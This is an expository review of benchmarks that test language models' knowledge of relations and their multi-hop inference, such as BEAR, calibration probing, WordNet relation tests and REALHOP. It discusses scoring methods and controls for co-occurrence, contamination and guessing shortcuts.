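| Ranks pairs by degree | "Known for": France and cheese, Belgium and wine | The order agrees with people's order |
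| Completes an analogy | Eye is to seeing as … | The model chooses "ear is to hearing" |

COMPS, with its pairs of sentences about robins and penguins, is a small version of the second design. The answer key usually comes from Wikidata or WordNet, so these benchmarks mostly measure how closely a model agrees with an explicit, human-built structure.

### Filling in a missing term

LAMA (2019) set the pattern for this research. It takes a triple such as (France, has-capital, Paris), puts it into a sentence and hides one term. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Its score for a relation, called precision at 1, is the share of sentences for which the correct token is the most probable.

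*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) describes several faults in LAMA. LAMA's most widely used part covers 41 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,000 triples for each, but every answer has to be a single token. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 88% of 194 country names into several tokens, so a test of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, would have to leave those countries out. The answer key also lists only one answer per question, even when several are correct. If the question asks for a country that borders Germany and the listed answer is Poland, a model that answers "Denmark" gets no point.

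The answers are also badly unbalanced. "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, because a random sample of Wikidata contains many tiny islands. A program that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72% on that relation.

### Ranking full statements

BEAR uses a fixed list of candidate answers instead of a gap to fill. It writes a complete statement for each candidate and counts the most probable statement, according to the model, as the model's answer. For a model that reads from left to right, a statement's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is also what the model is trained to maximize. For a model that fills in blanks, BEAR hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. BEAR can therefore give both kinds of model the same test, with answers of any length.

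One of Wiland and colleagues' items concerns the capital of Uganda and has four candidate answers. The log-probabilities in the table below are invented. Every statement contains the words "The capital of Uganda is", whose five tokens contribute −12.0 to each sum.

| Candidate | Log-probabilities of its tokens | Sum for the statement | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −2.6, −0.2 | −14.8 | −2.11 |
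| Bandar Seri Begawan | −5.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −17.4 | −1.93 |
| Thimphu | −3.0, −2.4, −0.2 | −17.6 | −2.20 |
| Buenos Aires | −7.0, −0.1 | −19.1 | −2.73 |

Kampala has the highest sum, so the model gets the point. The statement with Kampala is about 13 times (e^2.6) as probable as the next one, but the model would have gotten the same point with a smaller margin.

The last column shows why BEAR uses the sum. An average would favour Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei. Once a model has read "Bandar", the rest of the name is almost certain, and these predictable tokens raise the average. Wiland and colleagues found that averaging generally made scores worse.

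BEAR has 7,731 items on 60 relations, each with three wordings. Most relations have between 5 and 25 candidate answers, and each candidate is correct equally often, so a model can't raise its score by favouring one answer. BEAR leaves out relations that change often, such as where a person lives, and items that give the answer away, such as which company makes the Apple Watch.

Random guessing would score 4.7%. Among 22 models, Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 66.9%, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 13.5%. Larger models in the same family almost always did better. OPT scores, for example, rose from 16.4% with 125 million parameters to 47.9% with 30 billion.

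These scores mostly measure recall. Wiland and colleagues preferred well-known people, places and works because they wanted facts that could plausibly appear in a model's training text outside Wikipedia. Training text probably states most of these facts. BEAR also leaves out the general properties of concepts, so a model could score well on it and still be poor at inferring whether a Lundehund has lungs.

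### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

BEAR's point system ignores how sure a model was. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used the same items to measure calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The researchers converted the scores of the candidates into confidences that add up to 1:

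confidence(i) = exp(score_i) / Σ_k exp(score_k).

In the Uganda example, this gives Kampala 0.87, Bandar Seri Begawan 0.06, Thimphu 0.05 and Buenos Aires 0.01.

Kissling and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. Most of the 29 models were overconfident. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.11 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.45 for the smaller BERT model. Models that fill in blanks were generally much worse calibrated than left-to-right models of similar accuracy.

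Two adjustments to the confidence scores reduced Qwen3.5 9B's gap. The first subtracts the second-best candidate's confidence, which would lower Kampala's from 0.87 to 0.81. It reduced the gap to 0.05. The second uses five wordings of each statement and reduced the gap to 0.03. If four wordings lead to Kampala with a confidence of 0.8 each and the fifth leads elsewhere, Kampala's adjusted confidence is 4 × 0.8 / 5, or 0.64. Part of the second improvement may come from how the researchers handled disagreements between wordings. They kept the answer with the lowest confidence, which makes confident mistakes rarer.

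Words that express doubt had mixed effects, though adding "possibly" to the statements often improved calibration. Adding "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two Gemma 3 models, which suggests that these models did not treat it simply as a sign of certainty.

The number of candidate answers affects both accuracy and calibration. GPT-2 large got 49% right on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, when Kissling and colleagues offered it five candidates. Wiland and colleagues had measured 20% with the full list of 60. Guessing would score 20% with five candidates and 1.7% with 60, so the first result is about 2.5 times chance and the second about 12 times. Longer lists also made small left-to-right models better calibrated.

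Newer models of similar size did not recall more of BEAR's facts. Gemma 7B, from 2024, scored 62.4% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2%, while Gemma 3 12B scored 53.9% and Qwen3.5 9B scored 51.0%. Developers may have traded stored facts for other abilities, but the study did not test this. It included no model with more than 12 billion parameters, so its results do not show whether the same is true of the largest models.

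### Degrees and analogies

Some relations hold by degree, so a yes-or-no answer key does not suit them. Few people would dispute that France is known for cheese, but Belgium makes wine without being well known for it. For *A RELENTLESS Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities*, Ushio, Camacho Collados and Schockaert (2023) therefore had seven people rate pairs of names from 1 to 5 on five relations: rivalry, alliance, influence, similarity and what something is known for. The average ratings rank the pairs within each relation.

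A model reads a description of the relation and five clear examples, such as Apple and the iPhone. It then scores each new pair by how probable the pair is as another entry in the list, or by how probable "yes" is as the answer to whether it belongs there. Spearman's rank correlation compares the model's order with people's. For n pairs without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. With five pairs, a model that swaps the second and third scores 0.9, and one that swaps the first and last scores −0.6.

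The best single model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, averaged 0.62. Individual annotators averaged 0.77 when Ushio and colleagues compared each with the mean of the others. GPT-4 scored 0.57, but it had to sort a whole list of about 90 pairs at once because its developer did not release the probabilities that the usual procedure requires. These models are now old, and the comparison is mainly useful for the errors it shows. GPT-3 and OPT 13B both put Coca-Cola and Pepsi among the best examples of "known for", although Coca-Cola is not known for Pepsi. The names often appear together, and that seems to have outweighed the relation in the question. But closeness alone is not enough for a high score, since a baseline that measured only the similarity of the two names' word vectors scored 0.17.

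Analogy questions leave the relation unnamed. The model reads one pair, such as "eye" and "seeing", and chooses the candidate pair with the most similar relation, here "ear" and "hearing". Its score is the share of questions it gets right. A simple method represents each pair by the difference between its two word vectors and chooses the candidate with the highest value of

cos(v_seeing − v_eye, v_hearing − v_ear).

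A useful wrong candidate would be "eye" and "face", because the words are closely related but in a different way from the correct pair. Without such candidates, a model could succeed by choosing any pair whose words go together.

### Six relations, compared with people

The most direct tests of taxonomic relations use ordinary nouns instead of names. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) returned to the fill-in design to test six relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, antonymy, synonymy, and the part-whole relation in each direction. They took seven prompt templates for hypernymy from earlier research and wrote 33 for the other relations, which produced 10,507 prompts, such as "a wall is a part of a …". The answer key accepts any suitable noun that WordNet lists for any sense of the word, so a prompt can have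 many right answers.

Four people from a group of 48 answered each prompt, as did two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3. The largest model was Llama 3 70B. The researchers scored people and models on the same five measures.

| Measure | What it captures | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | How often the first answer is in the key | 0.90 for antonymy, 0.54–0.75 for the others | 0.57 for antonymy, typically about 0.30 for the others |
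| Completeness | The share of the key among the top answers | 0.38–0.50, apart from antonymy | Below 0.25, apart from antonymy |
| Symmetry | How often each word in a pair leads to the other | 0.88 for antonymy, 0.65 for synonymy | 0.67 for antonymy, 0.34 for synonymy |
| Prototypicality | How closely the answers match people's favourites and their order | Sets the standard | About 0.4 for antonymy, below 0.3 for the others |
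| Distinguishability | How many of 30 pairings of relations the answers keep apart, on average | 21.3 | 12.3 |

The models scored highest on antonymy on every measure. The models that fill in blanks also tended to produce antonyms in response to prompts for other relations. People completed "an answer is similar to a" with "response", "reply" and "solution", but five of the six models ranked "question" first. Cao and colleagues call this an antonymy bias and suggest that it comes from phrases such as "day or night", where opposites appear together. If so, co-occurrence explains both the high scores on antonymy and some of the errors on synonymy.

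The Llama models did at least as well as the much smaller RoBERTa models at going from a kind to a broader kind, or from a part to its whole. In the opposite direction, the best Llama model's soundness was 0.10 to 0.12 lower than that of the best fill-in-the-blank model. Cao and colleagues compare this gap to the reversal curse. Inferring that a Lundehund has lungs depends on Llama's stronger direction.

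Some of the gap between people and models comes from the procedure. People were told to answer with nouns, whereas the models just continued the sentence, so the top three words from Llama 3 8B after "an answer is similar to a" included "in". Pooling four people's answers probably also gives a better first answer than one person would. The answer key is also incomplete. People and all six models said that a professor is part of a "university", which the key does not accept.

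### Naming the relation between two definitions

A word can have several meanings, and the right relation between two words may depend on which meaning a model uses. "Day" is the opposite of "night", but a 24-hour day also contains a night. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, avoided this problem by giving models dictionary definitions instead of words. They also removed every pair in which a definition contained the word it defined, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by relying on which words occur together.

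The benchmark has 3,069 pairs of meanings from WordNet and its counterparts in other languages: 2,332 hypernymy pairs, 659 part-whole pairs and 78 antonymy pairs. Each meaning has a definition in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese, and the researchers tested all 25 combinations of languages. For each pair, the model classifies the second meaning as a broader kind, a narrower kind, an opposite, a whole or a part of the first. It then repeats the task with the definitions in reverse order.

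For example, suppose definition A is "a small singer with a red breast, common in gardens" and definition B is "a warm-blooded animal with feathers, wings and a beak". The correct answers are that B is a broader kind than A and that A is a narrower kind than B. Two answers count as one prediction only if they are inverses of each other. Otherwise the pair is marked "unmatched", which always counts as wrong.

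| What is B to A? | What is A to B? | Combined prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader kind | Narrower kind | Hypernymy | Right |
| Broader kind | Broader kind | Unmatched | Wrong, though one answer was right |
| Narrower kind | Broader kind | Hyponymy | Wrong, but consistent |
| Opposite | Opposite | Antonymy | Wrong, but consistent |
| Opposite | Part | Unmatched | Wrong and inconsistent |

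Requiring a model to get both orders right is strict. If it got each order right 70% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get both right only 49% of the time.

Cao and colleagues computed an F1 score for each of the three relations and averaged the scores. The table shows two baselines and the four language models, out of 17, that scored best without worked examples in the prompt.

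| | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Part-whole | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Only eight of the 17 models scored significantly above chance, and only GPT-5.6 Luna scored significantly above the classifier. The average gives the 78 antonymy pairs as much weight as the 2,332 hypernymy pairs, so a model's overall score depends heavily on a small, noisy part of the test. Adding five worked examples to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Qwen3.5 27B rose from 0.33 to 0.46, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 0.48 to 0.33. The language of the definitions made little difference to the models that beat chance.

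The classifier is a small neural network that receives a vector for each definition from an existing embedding model. Cao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own labels, using two thirds of the data at a time, and tested it on pairs whose meanings were not in the training data. Its score of 0.35 shows that the definitions contain enough information to identify many of the relations. The score does not show that the classifier has learned more about relations than most language models, which had no such training and were given at most five examples. The classifier may instead have learned how WordNet tends to word and label things.

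On average, the 17 models got both orders right for 22% of hypernymy pairs and only one right for another 39%. In 68% of those half-right cases, they gave both orders the same label, as if a robin could be a kind of bird and a bird could be a kind of robin. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned little about the direction of the relation.

A model that tends to choose one label would produce the same pattern. Since every pair appears in both orders, a perfect model would answer "broader kind" and "narrower kind" equally often. EuroLLM 22B answered "narrower kind" 83% of the time, and Qwen3.5 122B 68%. A model with this tendency gets one order right without comparing the definitions. Its score shows that it did not use the direction of the relation, but doesn't show whether it was able to.

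The models got both orders right for only 3% of part-whole pairs, and none beat the classifier on this relation. GPT-5.6 Luna used the labels "part" and "whole" for about 2% of its answers, although part-whole pairs make up 21% of the test. When models gave consistent but wrong answers about these pairs, they most often called the whole a broader kind.

The two relations can be hard to tell apart, since both place one thing within another. Rare terms in the prompt, such as "holonym", do not seem to cause this difficulty. Replacing them with plain descriptions left the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B almost unchanged, at 43.7% compared with 43.4%, though the researchers tried this on only one model.

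Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off for every model and required a single-token answer, a digit from 1 to 5, to measure knowledge of relations separately from reasoning ability. The scores therefore reflect immediate judgments. A model allowed to write before answering might identify the robin and the bird from their definitions and then recall how the two are related, much as writing down a bridge entity helps with two-hop questions.

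The answer format also lowered some models' scores. Gemma 4 12B gave a valid digit only 19% of the time, and invalid replies counted as wrong. Both GPT-5.6 models almost always gave valid digits, so invalid replies do not explain their scores. There is no human score for comparison, because few people could judge, for example, a Greek definition against a Japanese one, so it is unclear how far below human performance 0.48 is.

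### When one relation is much harder than another

In medicine, a score averaged over relations can hide a dangerous weakness. *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions built from the mental health part of PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph. One type of question names a drug and a disorder. The model chooses whether the drug is an approved treatment for the disorder (an indication), should be avoided (a contraindication), is used without formal approval for that disorder (off-label), or has none of these links to it.

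The strongest of the 15 models identified what type of thing a name referred to with 97–98% accuracy, but none of the 15 got more than 59% of the drug-disorder questions right. Accuracy across all the question types involving a given relation differed sharply between relations.

| Model | Indication | Contraindication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 43.6% |
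| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 31.8% |
| Average of all 15 models | 59.1% | 35.8% |

These percentages combine yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%, with four-way questions, where it would score 25%. Some of the difference could come from a different mix of questions for each relation. If the models tend to assume that a drug treats whatever disorder appears beside it, that would also raise the first column and lower the second. An overall score alone would not show that the models did worst on the relation where a mistake could do the most harm.

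The "none" answers rely on the closed-world assumption. Liu and colleagues took them from pairs of drugs and disorders that have no link in their part of the graph, and they acknowledge that a missing link does not make a claim false. A model that correctly identifies a treatment missing from the graph would therefore lose a point.

The benchmark also has what Liu and colleagues call two-hop questions, in which a model is told that a drug is linked to one disorder and that this disorder is linked to a second, and must decide whether the drug is linked to the second. The best model, GPT-4o, got 62% of the yes-or-no version right. Unlike the step from "dog" to "has lungs", this step does not follow from a rule, because a drug that treats one disorder may be useless or harmful for a related one. The model must have learned the third fact or guess it, so a low score here is weak evidence that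 it cannot combine two facts.

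## What can a benchmark score show about inference, and what can it not?

A model that correctly answers that a Lundehund has lungs may have inferred it, remembered a sentence, associated two words or made a lucky guess, and a benchmark score counts all of these as correct. The score can also understate what the model knows, because some wrong answers would have been right if the tester had asked differently. Researchers have controls for most of these problems, but each deals with only some of them.

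### How a model can score well without inferring

If a test's questions or answers appear in the training text, which researchers call contamination, a model can answer correctly without inferring anything. This is harmless in a test of recall but ruins a test of inference. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, gave BERT 576 prompts such as "A robin is a …" and had it choose among nine categories, including bird, tool and vehicle. BERT chose correctly 67.5% of the time overall, and 78.3% of the time for pairs that Wikipedia states in the form "X is a Y". Some of the other pairs probably appear in different wordings, such as "birds such as robins", so the comparison does not isolate what BERT inferred.

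**The two words appear near each other.** Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how often co-occurrence alone identifies the right answer. They used questions from LAMA and four open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they could count the documents that contained both the subject of a question and each possible answer. Always choosing the answer with the highest count was right about 60% of the time when the choice was limited to the answers that LAMA lists for the relation in question. GPT-J, the largest of the four models, did about equally well under the same restriction.

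Equal scores do not prove that GPT-J used the same method, and its mistakes are more direct evidence of how it answers. When asked who owns Bell Labs, it ranked Google above Nokia, the correct answer. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia does in 1,744. In 38% of its wrong answers, GPT-J chose something that appears with the subject more often than the correct answer does. That share reached 95% for facts whose subject and correct answer hardly ever appear together, although for such facts many wrong answers appear with the subject more often than the correct one.

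The effect of co-occurrence is also hard to separate from recall. Two names that appear together in thousands of documents are more likely to appear in a sentence that states how they are related. A model that only remembered stated facts would therefore also do better on pairs that co-occur often.

Kang and Choi tried to weaken the habit by fine-tuning GPT-J on only the half of a set of facts with the weakest co-occurrence. The model learned the rare facts in that half better than a model fine-tuned on a random half, but it did no better on new questions. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, similarly argue that models struggle to learn new facts from a few texts because they tend instead to learn which words occur together.

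Co-occurrence is a less certain explanation for the high scores on antonyms, because Cao and colleagues suggested it but did not test it. They did check how common each word was on its own, which had little to do with the scores. Another possible explanation is that antonym questions are clearer, since people also scored highest on them and agreed most on the answers. The answer key accepts an average of 1.1 antonyms per word but 8.9 broader terms, so a generous key does not explain the high scores.

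In 2015, Levy, Remus and colleagues examined classifiers that use the vectors of two words to predict whether one implies the other, as "cat" implies "animal". They found that the classifiers had learned whether one of the words was a typical hypernym, or broader term, rather than how the two words were related. Such a classifier would label a robin as an animal, but it would also label a hammer as an animal. A test reveals this problem only if it includes mismatched pairs such as "hammer" and "animal".

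A model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. For example, it can guess from the name alone that the University of Washington is in the United States. Nina Poerner and colleagues drew attention to such names in 2020. Grammar can also be a clue. Cao and colleagues report that the larger BERT model completed "a hammer is a" with words such as "tool" and "weapon", and "a hammer is an" with "object" and "instrument". A tester who writes "a moth is an" because the expected answer is "insect" therefore rules out most of the wrong answers. Cao and colleagues avoided this by asking each question with both "a" and "an" and combining the results.

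### How a model can score badly on what it knows

Ravichander and colleagues repeated their test in the plural, with prompts such as "Robins are …". BERT's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.1%, with errors such as answering that cars are trees. It was correct in both forms for only 36.6% of the words. If success in the singular and plural had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 30% (0.675 × 0.441), so a correct answer in one form was only weak evidence that BERT would be correct in the other.

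Models newer than BERT, which is from 2018, can also be sensitive to wording, though a current model is unlikely to call cars trees. When Rodriguez and colleagues reversed a question about inheritance, Gemma 2 2B changed its answer more than twice as often with one prompt as with another.

A benchmark score can understate what a model has learned when a word is ambiguous or the answer key is incomplete. Cao and colleagues point out that an earlier test covered orange the fruit and orange the colour in two identically worded questions, and counted only the model's first answer to each. A model that had learned both meanings could score no more than 50% on the word. Ravichander and colleagues sampled 50 errors that BERT made when it could answer with any word. In 14% of them, BERT's answer was a correct broader category that was missing from the key. In another 30%, the answer was very general,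 often a part of speech, as in "An imaret is a noun".

A test that forbids written steps can greatly understate what a model can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o combined two facts it knew in 92.8% of cases when it could write out its steps, but in only 7.6% when it had to answer at once.

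A trained probe can sometimes find a relation in a model's activity even if the model answers prompts poorly. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, sorted 3,600 pairs of concepts from ConceptNet into three groups by relation: taxonomic, part-whole, and functional (such as "used for"). A simple classifier trained on BERT's activity for these pairs identified the right group for 79% of new pairs, compared with 33% for guessing.

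Yet pairs in the same group hardly resembled each other in BERT's activity, with a correlation of 0.04 between similarity and shared group. After Gawin fine-tuned BERT on the task, accuracy rose to 90% and the correlation to 0.77. A classifier could therefore use the group information before fine-tuning, even though BERT's activity was not organised around it. Gawin did not prompt BERT with the same pairs, so we don't know whether BERT could have named the relations itself.

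Probes can also take shortcuts. As a check, Gawin shuffled the labels of the pairs, and accuracy fell to about a third. This rules out some faults in the procedure, but not the problem that Levy and colleagues found, because shuffling also breaks any link between a word such as "wheel" and its usual group, and a probe could have used such links when the labels were correct.

### Which part of a score bears on inference?

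A single score can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 pairs of things whose relation the training text implies. The tester words each question two ways and offers four answer choices each time. A search of the training text then finds that the two things in a pair appear together for 70 of the pairs, but never for the other 30.

| Pairs | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
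|---|---|---|---|
| Appear together (70) | 140 | 133 | 95% |
| Never appear together (30) | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| All (100) | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The 45% is the relevant figure for inference. The model may also have inferred some of the other 133 answers, but the tester cannot distinguish these from answers the model recalled or produced by association.

How good 45% is depends on the baseline. Choosing at random among four answers would score 25%. But suppose the tester deletes the subject from each of the 60 questions, so that the model sees only something like "Which of these does it have?", and the model still gets 40% right because some answers are more common than others. The fair comparison is then with 40%. If the model either works out an answer or guesses with a success rate of g, and its accuracy is s, the share it works out is

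k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

For the 30 pairs, the formula gives 27% with a baseline of 25%, but only 8% with a baseline of 40%. For the overall score of 80% and the random baseline, it would give 73%.

Thirty pairs is also a very small sample. A model whose true accuracy was anywhere from about 27% to 63% could easily score 45% by chance, so the tester cannot even be confident that the model beats the 40% baseline.

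Besides co-occurrence, missing knowledge could also explain the gap between 95% and 45%. Things that never appear together tend to be obscure, so the model may not know the premises. The tester can check this by asking about each premise separately. Suppose the model knows both premises for 18 of the 30 pairs, and correctly answers 18 of the 36 questions about those pairs (50%) and 9 of the other 24 (38%). The 50% is then the best measure of whether the model combines facts it knows, and the tester should still compare it with 40%.

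### Invented words, held-out categories and consistency

Invented words keep a model from recalling the tested fact. In the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, they also let the researchers control exactly what the model had read about each entity. Invented words do not stop a model from relying on association, so *COMPS* also needed distractors.

Holding out whole categories tests whether something learned about one part of a taxonomy applies to another. Ravichander and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's activity to decide whether one word was a hypernym of another, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

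| What the classifier received | Category seen in training | Category new |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| The possible hypernym alone | 48.4% | 47.5% |

The second row shows that the classifier could not succeed just by recognising typical hypernyms, because the researchers had balanced the pairs. But its 92.8% score did not reflect a general grasp of the relation. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise particular categories, such as vehicles or buildings, in BERT's activity, which helped little with a category it had not been trained on. Most of its errors (79.4%) were false positives. Training on more categories might have produced a more general classifier, so the result is better evidence about this classifier than about BERT.

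Consistency checks test the same knowledge in two ways. Examples include the singular and plural prompts and the test in which Cao and colleagues reverse the order of two definitions. Contradictory answers are strong evidence that the model did not apply the relation reliably. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that it did, because the model may have memorised both or made the same mistake twice.

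A test can also keep co-occurrence but make it uninformative. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) contains 3,985 possible inferences between statements, such as from "is interviewing" to "is asking". In every candidate, the two statements tended to hold for the same pairs of names in a large collection of web text, but people accepted only a third of the candidates as valid. Co-occurrence was therefore little help in telling valid inferences from invalid ones. Always answering "yes" gave an F1 score of 0.50, and comparing averaged word vectors gave 0.56.

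### Removing pairs that appear together

The most thorough way to rule out co-occurrence is to search the training text and discard every pair that appears there. This requires access to the text, which most developers keep private. Karmim and colleagues solved this by writing the text themselves and training small models on it. Yang and colleagues wanted to test large commercial models, so they searched public text collections instead.

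They wrote two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The bridge entity in that question is the year. They then removed shortcuts in several steps:

1. They chose pairs of facts that are well known separately but that writers rarely combine. They left out, for example, questions about who created the main character of a novel, because the novel and the author so often appear together.
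2. They removed questions that a different relation would also answer. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics, but a model could name the right host just by associating her with her own country.
3. They removed names that reveal a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku tried to guess the country from the name alone, and a question was dropped if either succeeded. The University of Washington was out, but Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, could stay.
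4. They searched six public collections, with about 4.8 billion different documents in total, for every known name of the first entity and of the answer. If any two of these names appeared in the same document, they discarded the question.

This reduced about 100,000 questions to 32,000. After cutting back the most common types and removing faulty items, Yang and colleagues had 7,232.

They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both facts. They also discarded a right answer if the model gave the same answer without the necessary information. For example, one model completed "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" with Albert Einstein, so it got no credit for naming Einstein when the question specified a person born in 1921. They also discarded right answers if the model wrote the bridge entity first.

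Of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. The table shows how often each combined the two facts without writing out its steps.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions connect their facts through a year. The search removed most of the others because people and universities often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Neither that score nor its overall score measures a general ability to combine facts.

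To check whether hidden shortcuts explained the success with countries, Yang and colleagues searched the web with Google and removed any remaining pairs that appeared together. Among the five models with enough questions left, scores fell by only about 3% of their original value. The researchers suggest that training text combines facts about countries more often. This fits the finding of Zhang, Wang and colleagues that a model can use a fact in the second step only if it has learned to combine that fact with others. Nobody has tested the explanation on these models.

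Writing out the steps nearly removed the difference between countries and years. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing anything down did not help; it scored 6.1%. In 96% of the cases where it wrote out its steps and still failed, it had named the wrong bridge entity.

When Yang and colleagues built a second test with nearly the same mix of questions but no filters, the models scored about three times as high on average. In *Compositional Celebrities*, an earlier test of two-hop questions, 85% of the pairs appeared together in a single public collection.

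The check for guessing may also be too strict, because it removes only right answers. A model that worked out that the prize went to Einstein loses credit if Einstein is also its default guess, while its wrong answers all remain in the count. The scores may therefore understate how often the models combined facts.

The developers of OLMo 7B, a small model, published its training text in the order the model read it, along with hundreds of saved versions of the model. Yang and colleagues could therefore search the actual training text instead of a substitute. They found 110 questions for which the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence, the model at some point knew both facts, and guessing was unlikely. OLMo answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of those only after it had learned both facts. That is a low rate from a weak model, but it is unusually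 good evidence that training on ordinary text can produce some inference from facts in the weights.

All 41 models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer models in *ImplicitHop* scored higher overall, but on different relations and with different filters, so the comparison does not measure progress.

### Removing a premise from the prompt

When the facts are in the prompt, a tester can delete one and see whether the model still answers correctly. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with popular benchmarks whose questions require several facts from a set of passages. Its behavioral necessity rate is the share of a question's steps whose removal makes the answer wrong, averaged over the questions that the model answers correctly with the full text. For a question with three steps, the share is 2/3 if the model fails after two of the three deletions.

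The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the full text | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 17.0% |

The models usually still found the answer when a supposedly essential fact was missing. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text hardly changed their accuracy, so the failures that did occur had to do with the missing facts.

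The models may have combined facts even if their necessity rate is low. If a tester deletes "dogs are mammals" from a prompt, a model that already knows this can supply the premise itself and complete the inference. When a test uses real people and places, the necessity rate cannot distinguish this kind of inference from a shortcut.

Tao and colleagues therefore rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added competing chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In one example, the question is which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. In the text, the son wrote "Winter Letters", which is in Harbor Museum, and a nephew wrote "Cedar Pages", which is in West Museum. A model can no longer answer correctly by finding the only museum in the text.

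The average necessity rate was 94.4% on the rebuilt questions. In a comparison on 73 questions, the rate was 23.3% for the original versions, 57.9% after the researchers changed the names and rewrote the evidence, and 91.3% after they also added the competing chains. On the full set, about two thirds of the models' wrong answers were the end of a competing chain.

Scores on the rebuilt questions also dropped much more for the older model than for the newer ones. On the same 73 questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 71.2% to 16.4%, while the average for the three current models fell from 94.9% to 82.8%. Current models can thus combine several facts from a prompt quite reliably, even when the text contains plausible alternatives.

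*REALHOP* does not test whether a model can combine facts in its weights. Tao and colleagues also note that the necessity rate measures whether an answer changes when a sentence is deleted, not how the model arrived at it. A model that declines to answer when a sentence is missing would also get a high rate.

### What a tester can conclude

Success on one relation may not carry over to another. GPT-4o combined facts linked by a country about 15 times as often as facts linked by a year, although the format and rules were the same. Scores on the fill-in test by Cao and colleagues were also much higher for antonyms than for other relations. A claim about inference should therefore name the relations tested.

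Failure is even harder to interpret, because it shows only that a model did not produce the answer with a particular wording and format. It is stronger evidence that the model cannot make the inference if the model knows the premises and still fails when the question is worded in several ways, the answer key is complete and the model has room to reason. Even then, the model might answer correctly with another prompt or a little fine-tuning.

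The table lists the main designs and the strongest claim that a good score on each can support.

| Design | What success supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions with no controls | The model can answer questions of this kind | Recall, co-occurrence or guessing |
| Several wordings, or both orders of a pair | The answers do not depend on one phrasing or order | The model memorised each version |
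| Mismatched pairs, such as "hammer" and "animal" | The model takes both words into account | It compares only how similar they are |
| Invented words, with the premises in the prompt | The model can apply stated facts to something new | It associates words within the prompt, or cannot do the same from its weights |
| Categories held out of a probe's training | The probe found a pattern that several categories share | The model does not use that pattern |
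| Known premises, with co-occurring pairs removed | The model combines facts in its weights | The search missed a statement in other words, or other relations work differently |
| Training text that the researchers wrote | The model infers facts that its text never stated | Larger models or ordinary text give different results |
| Deleting one premise from the prompt | The right answer depends on that premise | The model uses it in some unintended way |
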